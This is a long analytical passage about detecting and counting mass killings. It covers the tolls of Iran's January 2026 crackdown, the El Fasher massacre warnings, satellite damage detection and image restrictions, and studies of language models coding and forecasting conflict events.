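Several organisations tried to count the dead during the shutdown. DW's *Protests in Iran* (2026) compared the official toll with figures from Iran Human Rights and from HRANA, a US-based news agency run by Iranian activists. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives a later count from a human rights news agency, evidently HRANA. The highest figure in the table is from GICJ's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Human Rights Impact of External Military Strikes*, which cites only "estimates" as its source.

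| Date | Counted by | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January | Iran Human Rights | At least 3,428 protesters | Verified directly or through two independent sources, with data from Health Ministry insiders |
| About 19 January | HRANA | 4,519 | Confirmed, with more than 9,000 further cases under investigation |
| 21 January | Iranian government | 3,117 | Official total, including security forces |
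| 22 January | Iran Human Rights | More than 25,000 | Estimate |
| 28 January | HRANA | 6,221 | Confirmed, with 17,091 further cases under investigation |
| 23 February | HRANA | More than 7,000 | Includes up to 6,500 protesters |
| By September | Iranian government | 3,038 | Published list of names |
| Undated | GICJ | Up to 30,000 in 48 hours | Unattributed estimates |

The government classified 690 of the dead in its official total as rioters and the other 2,427 as martyrs, a group that combined "innocent people" with members of the security forces. Officials maintained that terrorists killed the martyrs. If so, the state killed fewer than 1,000 people, which is below the Early Warning Project's threshold for a mass killing.

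Relatives told DW that before releasing a body, the authorities demanded a signed statement that the dead person had belonged to the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Revolutionary Guards. Families who refused had to pay "bullet money". Each signed statement recorded a dead protester as a militiaman but left the total number of deaths unchanged, so comparing totals would not reveal the falsehood.

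Iran Human Rights' count of 3,428 protesters killed is a minimum. The group announced on 19 January, in *Documented Figures Far Below Reality of Protester Killings* (2026), that it would stop issuing daily figures because it could not verify deaths to its usual standard. Hospital records also miss some of the wounded, because injured protesters stayed away for fear of arrest and, according to an eye surgeon quoted by DW, medical staff generally avoid reporting cases that could lead to prosecutions.

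HRANA's confirmed total rose by about 1,700 in the roughly nine days to 28 January, then by about 800 in the next 26 days. Most of the 17,091 cases under investigation were evidently still unconfirmed by late February. They may include many real deaths that are hard to verify, but also duplicates and missing people who turned out to be in prison.

The highest estimates are much harder to assess. DW reports Iran Human Rights' figure of more than 25,000 without giving a method. The group points out that, over the previous five years, the government had announced an average of only 12 percent of the executions the group had verified. Dividing the official toll of 3,117 by 0.12 gives about 26,000, but there is no good reason to assume that a government conceals the same share of street killings as of executions. According to UN Geneva (2026), the shutdown made it impossible in January to verify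 civil society estimates of up to tens of thousands of deaths.

If the Kahrizak figure of 900 were the toll for Tehran province, which has about a sixth of Iran's population, the same death rate nationwide would imply about 5,400 deaths. Families also looked for bodies in hospitals and at a Tehran cemetery, so the province's toll may have been higher. But the capital may have been deadlier than most places, and some of the bodies at Kahrizak may have had nothing to do with the protests. This rough estimate suggests that the official toll is low but lends little support to the figure of 30,000.

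According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the UN mission's September report concluded that killings took place on a massive scale in every province and that many of the violations amounted to crimes against humanity. The report did not settle the death toll. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), Hossain told the Human Rights Council that at least 221 children had reportedly died and that the true overall toll might be "significantly higher" than the government's list of 3,038 names. That list is 79 short of the January total, but it is more useful because researchers can match its names against other lists to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them.

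Concealment caused only part of the delay. Iran refused the mission entry, and fear of reprisals kept witnesses away, but a UN hiring freeze also left the mission short of staff. In the year before the March paper, the mission never had more than about 60 percent of its staff, and for several months it had around 20 percent. It went five months without a Persian interpreter.

### How the authorities found protesters afterwards

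The number of arrests is as uncertain as the number of deaths. Iran Human Rights estimated about 25,000 by 19 January, and another group estimated more than 50,000 by the end of February. Officials gave lower figures that are hard to reconcile. The judiciary said in February that it had received 10,538 people for prosecution, but seven months later Anadolu Agency's *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests* (2026) reported a total of only 6,000. The police chief may have counted only arrests by the police, not those by the Revolutionary Guards or intelligence agencies.

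Evidence that Iran has facial recognition is strong. Forbidden Stories' *Eyes of Iran* used leaked data from Russian and Iranian companies to show that the government had secretly acquired FindFace, a Russian facial recognition program. It also obtained a video of the program in use at a Tehran metro station. The New York Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) includes testimony that the authorities used such tools against protesters, from people who said that facial recognition software and location data had wrongly identified them.

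It is unknown how much these tools contributed to the arrests. In AP's *Iranian security use dragnet spanning entire country to arrest protesters* (2026), an activist who documents detentions said officials were reviewing footage from street cameras, shops and drones to trace people to their homes or workplaces. Software would speed up this work, but officers can also do it by eye. The UN mission's March account of the arrests does not mention facial recognition.

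Some arrests relied on older methods. Security forces detained wounded protesters in hospitals, where they could find them without cameras or phone data. The activist's committee had verified more than 2,200 names, including those of 106 doctors. Human Rights Watch's *Tsunami of Arbitrary Arrests, Enforced Disappearances* (2026) reports that the authorities systematically refused to tell families where detainees were.

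The sequence fits Ritter and Conrad's argument about failed prevention. Iran's surveillance did not stop the protests from reaching 190 cities, and the government then turned to harsher repression. The sequence also resembles the pattern Gohdes found in Syria, since security forces fired into crowds during the shutdown and pursued particular people afterwards. The massacre required only guns and a way to turn off the network, so if AI contributed, it probably contributed more to the later arrests than to the killing.

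Between March and the end of August, Iran executed at least 29 men arrested in connection with the protests, five of them in public, according to Hossain. Iran was still pursuing protesters in October, when Reuters published *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026).

### Two years of warnings about El Fasher

In El Fasher, by contrast, outsiders had more than two years' notice. Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee gives the most detailed account of the warnings. Nathaniel Raymond directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, which uses satellite images and public sources to monitor atrocities, but he testified in a personal capacity.

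The lab documented the RSF's systematic killing of Masalit civilians in West Darfur in mid-2023. Its analysts concluded from the path of burned settlements that the RSF would next try to encircle El Fasher. As many as 1.5 million people, mainly ethnic Fur and Zaghawa, had sought safety in the city and the camps around it. By July 2023 the lab considered a full-scale attack likely and expected the RSF to kill people for their ethnicity if it captured the city.

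That month Raymond privately briefed members of the UN Security Council. When British diplomats asked what could prevent a massacre, Raymond recommended moving a rapid reaction brigade of peacekeepers from neighbouring South Sudan. The rains had made the roads impassable for the RSF's pickup trucks, which left about four months to act. But the force would have needed a new UN mandate, an agreement with Sudan's government, aircraft and field hospitals, and Raymond admitted at the time that the Council was unlikely to approve it.

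The lab predicted who would attack whom more accurately than it predicted when. In November 2023 it concluded that an assault on El Fasher was imminent, but the city did not fall for another 23 months. In early 2024 the lab stopped taking money from the US State Department so that it could issue warnings independently. Its first independent public report, on 16 April 2024, identified arson attacks on nine villages west of El Fasher and said that the siege had begun.

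The siege lasted more than eighteen months. The RSF burned the farming villages that supplied the city, bombarded the city itself and eventually surrounded it with an earthen wall that trapped people who tried to flee. The lab published nearly 70 reports during the siege. Between July 2023 and the massacre, Raymond and colleagues also briefed British officials more than two dozen times, including the foreign ministry's atrocity prevention team and senior staff of the foreign secretary. The Security Council demanded an end to the siege in Resolution 2736 in June 2024 but sent no force to end it, and the RSF kept the city surrounded for another sixteen months.

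### After the city fell

The RSF captured El Fasher in late October 2025. Communication with the city largely broke down, but RSF soldiers did little to keep the massacre secret, filming themselves killing civilians and posting the videos online. Nothing in Raymond's account suggests that the RSF used AI to choose victims or hide the killing.

The UN human rights office later concluded that at least 6,000 people had died in the first days. Raymond's testimony gives the period as six days, while *Sudan’s RSF Militia Committed Genocide, UN Probe Finds* (Diarra, 2026) gives it as 72 hours. The Yale lab believes as many as 60,000 people may have died in October and November. It based this estimate on accounts from people on the ground, UN figures, reports by Sudanese journalists, and more than 150 piles in satellite images that looked like clusters of bodies.

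The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because the higher one covers a longer period. But satellite images do not show how many people are in a pile of bodies, and they also show the RSF burning and burying bodies for months. Raymond expects this will probably make a full count impossible. The soldiers' videos made the massacre public while the disposal of bodies was still destroying evidence of its size.

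Investigators could say more about the RSF's purpose. In February 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reported signs of genocide, and in July it went further, finding that the atrocities bore the markers of genocide, according to allAfrica's *'El Obeid Must Not Become the Next Crime Scene' Warn UN Investigators* (2026). According to allAfrica's *RSF Atrocities in El Fasher 'A Stain on the Conscience of Humanity'* (2026), Amnesty International found crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing, and reported that fighters had deliberately targeted children.

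In both Iran and El Fasher, the highest published toll is about ten times the lowest. This gap hardly affects a yes-or-no forecast of whether deaths will pass 1,000, since almost every figure is well above that threshold, but it affects forecasts of the number of deaths far more. UCDP's 2026 figures for one-sided violence in Africa, which El Fasher helped to push up, also depend on which toll its coders accept.

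### Was response the bottleneck?

El Fasher is strong evidence that detecting a threat well does not guarantee that civilians will be protected. The lab identified the city, the attackers and the likely victims 27 months in advance, and told people who could act. Raymond calls the failure preventable. *A Genocide Was Committed in Sudan's El Fasher* (Dafallah, 2026) reports that nobody had been held accountable a year after the massacre.

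Raymond is also a party to the dispute, and the officials who received the briefings might describe them differently. Some may have discounted the warnings after the assault that the lab called imminent in November 2023 did not happen. That would not excuse inaction once the siege began, because by then officials no longer needed a forecast to know that the city was in danger. They lacked an easy and safe way to protect it, or the will to use a harder one, and better satellite images would not have given them either.

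The case reveals less about concealment, because the RSF besieged El Fasher in full view of satellites.

The view that detection never mattered is harder to defend in Iran's case, because faster reports from the streets on 8 January could have reached Iranians who were deciding whether to go out the next day. Those reports would probably not have brought outside help in time. Only five days separated Khamenei's speech about rioters from the start of the massacre, and the Human Rights Council did not hold its special session until 23 January, two weeks after the worst killing. An argument that considers only governments and international bodies overlooks the people in danger, who also use warnings. In El Fasher, however, even a perfect warning would have done little for people already trapped behind the wall.

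In July 2026 the UN investigators warned that El Obeid, also in Sudan, must not suffer the same fate.

### Massacres that never become case studies

Both massacres were unusually difficult to hide. The killings in Iran took place in front of huge crowds in every province and filled hospitals and morgues. Organisations abroad already had contacts who could send evidence. At El Fasher, a specialist team had been watching by satellite for more than two years, and the perpetrators published videos of their crimes. A government that killed 1,000 people in one remote district, with disciplined soldiers and nobody watching beforehand, would have a better chance of hiding it.

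The mass killings in Iran and El Fasher are known only because attempts to conceal them failed, so these two cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed. The evidence from both would look the same even if other mass killings had gone undetected.

Some deaths in Iran may remain hidden even though the January massacre is known. The authorities detained tens of thousands of people, many families could not find out where their relatives were, and the UN mission has raised concerns about enforced disappearances. Deaths in secret detention have fewer witnesses than public shootings, and the guards may be the only people who know when a detainee died.

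## Satellite monitoring when reports stop

Satellites can still photograph an area when a communications blackout cuts off witnesses. Their images can show burned villages, new camps and collapsed buildings in places that nobody can enter or phone. But the images show little of what happens indoors, and the companies and governments that own the satellites can withhold them.

### What each sensor detects

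Optical satellites photograph the ground by reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Thermal sensors measure heat, and night-light sensors measure artificial light. Companies sell the sharpest images. The European Union's Copernicus programme provides images from its Sentinel satellites for free, and US agencies provide free fire and night-light data.

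| Sensor | Approximate detail | New image | Signs it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial optical, sharpest | 30–50 cm | Daily or better, if someone orders it | Burned houses, watchtowers, fresh graves, market stalls |
| Commercial optical, routine | 3–4 m | About daily | Burned villages, new compounds, earth walls |
| Sentinel-2 (free optical) | 10 m | About every 5 days | Burned villages, large earthworks |
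| Sentinel-1 (free radar) | 5 by 20 m | Every 6–12 days | Collapsed buildings, large earthworks |
| Thermal | 375 m | Several times a day | Fires that are still burning |
| Night light | 750 m | Nightly | Towns that have lost power or people |

A body lying on the ground covers a little under one square metre, which is about ten pixels in an image with 30 cm pixels but less than 1 percent of a single Sentinel-2 pixel. Free images like Sentinel-2's therefore could not have shown the apparent bodies at El Fasher that Bussey (2025) described in *Trump has 'leverage' to stop Sudan killings*. A burned village is much easier to find because the scar covers many pixels, even when each pixel is 10 metres wide.

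Most of these signs have more than one possible explanation. Farmers burn fields, towns go dark when fuel runs out, and markets close for holidays. Freshly dug ground may be a mass grave or a drainage ditch. Analysts can use a fire detection to decide where to look and a detailed image to check whether houses burned, but they usually still need a survivor's account to learn who set the fire.

Radar images are hard to read by eye, so analysts compare them mathematically. Each pixel is a complex number that records the strength and phase of the echo. For two images of the same place, s₁ and s₂, the standard comparison is

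coherence = |⟨s₁s₂*⟩| / √(⟨|s₁|²⟩ ⟨|s₂|²⟩)

where the angle brackets mean an average over neighbouring pixels and the star marks the complex conjugate. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Deep Learning-based Damage Mapping with InSAR Coherence Time Series* (2021) explains that a concrete building reflects radar in the same way on every pass, so its coherence stays high. If the building collapses, the rubble scatters the waves differently and coherence drops. Water has almost no coherence at any time, because its surface changes in less than a second. Crops and trees also change between passes, which makes a hamlet of small huts among fields a much harder target than a city block.

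A radar satellite can produce a usable image sooner than an optical satellite that passes more often, because radar works through cloud. Suppose cloud hides a region on 70 percent of passes during the rainy season. After an attack, the average wait for a clear image would be about 14 days from an optical satellite that passes every five days, and six days from a radar satellite that passes every 12.

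### Finding destroyed buildings in Syria

People can inspect a few suspicious places by eye but not a whole country every week. Earlier data on wartime destruction came from eyewitnesses or from analysts who marked images by hand, and *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and Groeger, 2020) calls such data scarce, incomplete and potentially biased. *Artificial intelligence tool developed to monitor via satellite the destruction of buildings* (CVC, 2021) puts the price of labelling that study's entire Syrian dataset by hand at about 200,000 dollars. Repeating the work for new images would cost almost as much again each time.

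*Monitoring War Destruction from Space Using Machine Learning* (Mueller, Groeger and colleagues, 2021) describes the published version of the method, in which a neural network scores small patches of detailed optical images on how likely they are to contain a destroyed building. The training examples came from UNOSAT, the United Nations satellite centre, whose analysts had marked damage in Syrian cities.

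UNOSAT had assessed each city on only a few dates, so the researchers used those assessments to infer labels for the other images. *An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* (2024) notes that nobody was rebuilding in Syria during the fighting. If an analyst marked a building as destroyed in one month, it was therefore also destroyed in every later image, and a building that was still standing had been standing in every earlier one. This method would give wrong labels where a government quickly cleared the rubble and rebuilt.

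A second program then adjusts each patch's score using the surrounding area and other images of the same spot. A patch that looks destroyed in only one image, among intact neighbours, is more likely to be a false alarm than one that looks destroyed in several images of a ruined street.

The adjustment matters because destroyed buildings are rare even in a war, so most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even if its error rate is low. Suppose, using invented rates, that a detector flags 90 percent of destroyed patches and 5 percent of intact ones. The table shows what share of its flags would be correct using one image, and using only patches flagged in two images in a row. The last column assumes that errors in the two images are independent.

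| Share of patches destroyed | Correct flags, one image | Correct flags, two images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |

A second image would help less than it would if errors were independent, because a scrapyard may look like rubble in every picture. The detector would work best in a city already known to be under bombardment and worst where a warning would be most useful, such as a quiet district where soldiers have just burned the first few houses.

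A tool with low precision can still be useful if people check its flags. In a region of 100,000 patches with 0.1 percent destroyed, the two-image rule would flag about 330 patches, 81 of which would contain real damage. An analyst could check them in a day or two, but only with access to detailed images.

### Free radar as an alternative

*An Open-Source Tool for Mapping War Destruction at Scale in Ukraine* says that the most accurate damage detectors use detailed optical images. These images often cost thousands of dollars each, according to The Debrief, and clouds can hide the ground. The Ukraine tool instead looks for changes in a series of free Sentinel-1 radar images, though it was still trained on UNOSAT's labels.

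A newer method from two Munich universities needs no labels. It searches the same free radar data for drops in coherence, and AlphaGalileo's *Using public satellite imagery* reports that it can identify destruction from the next image. That image may be up to 12 days away, so what lead author Daniel Racek calls "almost in real time" means days rather than hours. The method's main advantage for atrocity monitoring is that it could work in a country where the UN has never mapped damage. It would still have trouble with rare events, and at Sentinel-1's resolution nobody can tell a shelled house from one its owner demolished.

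Investigators already use free radar data in this way. The investigative group Bellingcat built a Sentinel-1 tool to find possible damage in Iran and the Gulf, according to Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data*.

### What leaves no mark on the ground

All of these methods depend on physical change outdoors, so they cannot detect an arrest at night, a disappearance or a killing in a cell. In Xinjiang, satellite images revealed the camps but not how many people were inside.

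Killings spread across many towns are hard to detect even when the victims are buried in cemeteries. Suppose a government kills 1,000 people in a year, five in each of 200 towns with 50,000 inhabitants. At a death rate of six per thousand, each town would normally bury about 300 people a year, and chance would often move that number up or down by 17. Five extra graves would not stand out in any town, though the 1,000 deaths would meet the Early Warning Project's threshold.

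Precise surveillance favours targeted killing. Gohdes found that a larger share of the Syrian government's killings was targeted where internet access was better. A map of destroyed buildings would record much of the shelling but almost none of the targeted killings. If a government began using AI to find and kill its opponents individually instead of shelling their neighbourhoods, the map would show an improvement whether or not fewer people were dying. Analysts who rely more on satellites because other reports have stopped could therefore be more easily misled by such a change than before.

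### Alerts rather than forecasts

Most images show harm after it has begun. A satellite that passes every five days has a 40 percent chance of passing during a two-day massacre like the one in Iran, and even an image taken during the massacre would be too late for a warning. Satellites are more useful when perpetrators need weeks or months of outdoor work, for example to build camps or an earth wall around a city, or to burn the villages that supply it. Images of that work can support a forecast of what will follow.

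Public alerts may also increase violence when attackers do not fear punishment. Mueller and Groeger point out in *Tracking wartime destruction from space* that attackers often destroy buildings to make people flee, and news of the destruction helps them by spreading terror. They suggest that covert monitoring might be better in such cases, although civilians would then have no alerts to help them decide when to leave.

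### How companies came to withhold images of the Middle East

American companies supply many of the detailed images that investigators use. Planet Labs operates more than 200 satellites, and its largest US rival is Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence. Both began to restrict access to images after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026.

In early March, Planet began delaying the release of its images of the Gulf states by 96 hours, but not those of Iran, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Within days it had lengthened the delay to two weeks and, the Columbia Journalism Review reports, extended it to all of Iran. Both companies said that no government had ordered this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Planet said it wanted to stop hostile forces from using its images to attack allied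 personnel and civilians.

On 4 April Planet went further and said it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely, this time to comply with a request the US government had made to all providers (Shakil 2026, Reuters). The restriction covered images taken since 9 March, with exceptions decided case by case. Vantor told Space.com that its own controls did not follow any specific US request (Gohd, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

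SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced that Planet had lifted the limits in early July. Kener's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026) says Planet reopened about 250,000 images. By November, Planet was again restricting images at the US government's request, and the limits on American images covered large parts of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, according to Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) says investigators use images of Gaza and southern Lebanon to assess damage to civilian property. The restrictions were still in place in early December.

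The security argument is reasonable, since a fresh image of an airbase could help Iran aim missiles at it. But Abdel-Ghani notes that earlier images had shown that American strikes hit schools and homes, and that Iranian attacks had damaged US bases more than the administration acknowledged. A government may ask for images to be withheld both to protect its forces and to hide embarrassing evidence, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

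The US government made its request to protect American troops, but the request also made it harder for outsiders to check Iran's prisons and cemeteries for evidence of repression after the January massacre, without the Iranian government having to do anything.

### Requests, licences and other suppliers

The US government also has formal powers to restrict satellite imagery. Private operators of American imaging satellites need a federal licence, which lets the government limit what they collect or sell on national security grounds. A 1996 law also restricts how detailed American companies' images of Israel may be. KeepTrack emphasises, however, that officials made a request in April and did not issue an order. A request can be very effective when the government is the companies' main customer, and it leaves less of a public record than an order would.

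Tighter rules may follow, as the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, the Israeli news site NEWSru reported on 2 December 2026. The site also quotes the space commerce expert Kevin O'Connell as saying that China could easily provide images of the same areas. That would weaken the military case for the restrictions, but human rights investigators could hardly count on a Chinese company for images of Xinjiang.

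Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites filled part of the gap. In May the *Washington Post* counted at least 228 damaged buildings and items of equipment on American bases around the Gulf. It started from 128 images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published and checked 109 of them against Sentinel-2 images (Kelevitch 2026, *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*). The method worked because Iran wanted the world to see the damage. Iran would not publish detailed images of its own mass graves, and Sentinel-2 images alone are too coarse to identify most of those graves.

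Access to European satellite data can be restricted too. The Council of the EU's *Decision (CFSP) 2026/1716* (2026) accepted an American request to delay Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. In 2023, Sentinel-1 data usually appeared within three hours. The decision lists the zone's five corners, contrary to Geoawesome's statement that the EU has not published the boundary. All five are at sea, so the delay barely affects atrocity monitors at present. But it has no end date, and the same procedure could apply to land.

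An unannounced restriction would be worse than an announced one, because analysts might attribute missing images to cloud or a technical fault. One may already have been imposed over the Red Sea, where Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found abrupt gaps in Sentinel-2 coverage that looked deliberate.

Governments can also withdraw images that they have bought. Ukraine lost access to some American imagery in March 2025. According to European Space Imaging's *EUSI Confirms Uninterrupted Satellite Imagery Support for Ukraine and European Security* (2025), the cut affected only images that the US government had bought and shared through an intelligence programme. The company, which resells such images, continued its own sales.

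### Who pays for the analysts

Satellite images need people to interpret them, and Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab has done much of the public work on Sudan and Ukraine. In 2023 the State Department paid for the lab's report on burned villages in Darfur, according to Sudan War Monitor's *American-funded conflict monitors release report with satellite photos*. The department did not fund Raymond's later warnings about Sudan, but it still funded the lab's search for Ukrainian children taken to Russia.

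That funding stopped in February 2025. The lab had started in 2022 with $6 million in federal money, and the State Department later gave it six more weeks to preserve evidence, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025). Seventeen members of Congress feared that the evidence had been permanently deleted. The department denied this and said the data were on a platform owned by MITRE, a non-profit, KRDO reported.

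Fratsyvir (2025) reported that in June the lab was preparing to lay off staff from 1 July. Private donors then gave enough to keep it open until the following January, according to Yale Daily News' *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*. The lab was therefore still working when El Fasher fell in October 2025, and Raymond still directed it in 2026.

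## Experiments with AI that reads, forecasts and fabricates

Yale's lab needs trained people to interpret its images, and so do the projects that turn news reports into event data. AI can do some of this reading much faster. It can also forecast violence and make it easier for governments to fake or dispute evidence. All three uses can produce false alarms, which show or predict violence that does not happen, and false reassurances, which leave out real violence. False alarms waste time and reduce trust, but people usually check them, while they may never check a place that looks quiet.

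### How software codes an incident

The Triggers of Mass Killing project was an early attempt to automate this work. *Visualization Techniques to Enhance Automated Event Extraction* (Henn, Sticha and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers know more about which countries are at risk of state-led mass killing than about when it starts. The project therefore searched old news reports for nine kinds of event that might set it off, such as coups, assassinations and cancelled elections.

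For coups, the team collected 602,939 articles about the 69 countries that had a state-led mass killing between 1989 and 2017. People labelled 551 articles by hand, and a program learned from these to recognise reports of coups. It gave each word in an article a weight, which in its usual form is

weight = (uses in the article) × log(all articles / articles containing the word)

so a word counts most if it is frequent in one article and rare elsewhere. Many of the most telling words turned out to be the names of countries and past coup leaders, which would not help to spot a coup by an unknown colonel. Some articles also counted as coup reports in the full collection but not in a smaller one, possibly because the weights depend on which other articles are present.

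Large language models can label articles without hand-labelled examples. A researcher gives the model an article and a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for choosing between them, and asks for a label. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, show why this can be difficult with the example of an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. Announcing the strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it after negotiations as yielding. Reports of these three events use nearly the same words, so a model has to apply the rules to tell them apart.

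He and colleagues tested four small open models on 1,033 such examples with 15 possible labels. They scored them by F1, which is high only if precision and sensitivity both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The models' average F1 was 0.46 when they were given only the category names and 0.63 when they were given a detailed codebook. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21 percent of the labels in a subset of the examples, even though the rules stayed the same, so the labels evidently depended on more than the rules. An older system designed around this codebook scored 0.82.

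Newer models also make many mistakes. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, had GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, sort 37,709 terrorist incidents into nine types of attack using only the categories' names. It agreed with the human coders 71 percent of the time. Finding the relevant articles was harder. Of 322 BBC articles, 53 were about conflict, and an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, found only six of them. GPT-6 Luna's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was even lower than Qwen's, at 0.14. A clear definition of conflict might have helped, but people who could correct the software's mistakes never see the articles it wrongly filters out.

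Human coders also disagree with one another. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students and 13 models applied the same codebooks to texts from 14 political science studies. On the seven clearest tasks, the students' agreement averaged 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the students and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. The students had not trained together or discussed hard cases, so a practised team would set a higher standard.

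Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people review the texts on which several models disagree. This would help a small monitoring team decide which texts to check, but it would not catch a clearly written lie. If a state news agency reports that soldiers killed 40 terrorists, every coder may agree on the label even if the dead were villagers.

### Invented numbers and merged massacres

Before coding events, a project has to work out which articles describe the same one. If it splits the articles about one massacre into two groups, it may count the victims twice, and if it merges the articles about two massacres, it records only one event. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, tested methods for this grouping on 500 articles that experts at the Global Terrorism Database had sorted into 371 events. The best method, which used the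 small model GPT-4o-mini, reproduced 203 of those groups exactly.

AI worked better as an assistant. When experts could see a model's suggestions, they extracted the details of each event in 25 percent less time. When models worked without an expert and an article did not give a detail such as the number of deaths, most models correctly left it blank only about a quarter of the time and otherwise made something up.

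A model that invents death tolls for reports that give none could distort a forecast that depends on a death threshold. For example, if a country has 500 recorded deaths and 400 further reports with no toll, a model that invents tolls averaging two deaths for 300 of those reports would raise the total to 1,100. Treating every missing toll as zero could make the total too low.

Articles that cover several attacks also cause problems. *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), a project on the history of violence in Colombia, found that GPT was nearly perfect at summarising a single attack but struggled when an article described more than one. The researchers discarded those articles, assuming that each attack had also been reported separately. That assumption is reasonable where journalists can work freely, but after a blackout an investigator's summary may be the only account of most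 of the killings, and the same filter would discard it.

University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Publication of a paper* (2025) describes work by Laura Braun and Christian Oswald, who used language models to extract facts such as the number of victims from ACLED's records of abductions and forced disappearances. This could help analysts follow a government's switch from open killing to disappearances, but only where someone has reported them.

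### Soldiers, rebels and civilians

Forecasters of mass killing need to distinguish battles from attacks on civilians. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested whether language models could do this with ACLED's records from Nigeria and Cameroon. Google's small Gemma model labelled 62 of 339 battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake, so a system built on it would produce false alarms.

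Mistral, another small model, was 22.5 percentage points less likely to recognise an attack on civilians in Nigeria if state forces had carried it out. The bias varied, and in Cameroon a third model, OLMo, recognised state violence more often than other violence.

The four general-purpose models were 62 to 79 percent accurate. Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on 81,104 African events. These were 94 to 97 percent accurate, although one still recognised state violence in Nigeria significantly less often. Muki and Owolabi also stress that every model labelled state forces' actions as violence against civilians less often, in one case by 36 percentage points. This difference is weaker evidence of bias because it does not account for how often each side actually attacked civilians.

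### Languages and unfamiliar armed groups

In *LEMONADE*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on ACLED events reported in 20 languages. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for English and the two languages they single out as lagging.

| Task and model | English | Burmese | Somali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of event, GPT-4o | 72 | 71 | 80 |
| Type of event, GPT-4o mini | 65 | 52 | 58 |
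| Type of event, Llama 3.1 8B | 55 | 38 | 24 |
| Details of event, GPT-4o | 85 | 71 | 72 |

The largest model could identify the type of event in Burmese or Somali about as well as in English, but it was worse at the details. The small open model, which a local group might be able to run for free, did much worse in both languages. Comparisons between languages are rough because the events differ. For example, nearly all the Korean and Japanese reports concern peaceful protests, so a program that always answers "peaceful protest" scores about 99 percent. The test does not include Tigrinya or Uyghur, the languages of many victims in Tigray and Xinjiang.

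Models are poor at identifying armed groups that were absent from their training data, whatever the language. The best model trained on this dataset scored 84.5 percent on participants that appeared in its training data and 12.6 percent on those that did not. No method scored above 30.4 percent on the unseen participants. A newly formed militia is therefore among the actors that automated coding is most likely to get wrong, and it may also be among the most dangerous.

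In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions in Burmese and in Lingala, which people speak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The models had to find human rights violations in Russian, Ukrainian and English texts. Claude Sonnet 4 did well, with an F1 score of 0.83, but two small open models flagged more than 80 percent of the harmless texts. The result suggests that Burmese speakers could direct the better models in their own language, but it does not show that the models can read Burmese reports.

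### AI forecasters against people

AI forecasters have quickly caught up with skilled people on questions about public news. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, language models forecast better than the average member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI now probably forecasts as well as superforecasters.

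*AI forecasting in 2026* also gives results from the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. One bot placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025, and another placed 33rd of more than 1,100 in spring 2026. But the second bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters, so most of the people it beat had answered fewer questions.

Some of this skill may come from other forecasters. For some of its questions, ForecastBench shows participants the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters were less accurate than the price they had seen and that none had demonstrably beaten it, so copying the price would have been a strong strategy. Nobody runs a prediction market on secret massacres in remote districts, and traders in such a market would have little information.

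Tests on conflict are less encouraging, though they used older models. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to predict whether conflict deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level over a 30-day period. The first test gave the models only the country's name and the dates. The second added the number of conflict events in each of the previous three months.

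| Forecaster | Information | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Recent violence, no country name | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 | Country and dates | 0.37 |
| Always predicting a rise | None | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.33 |
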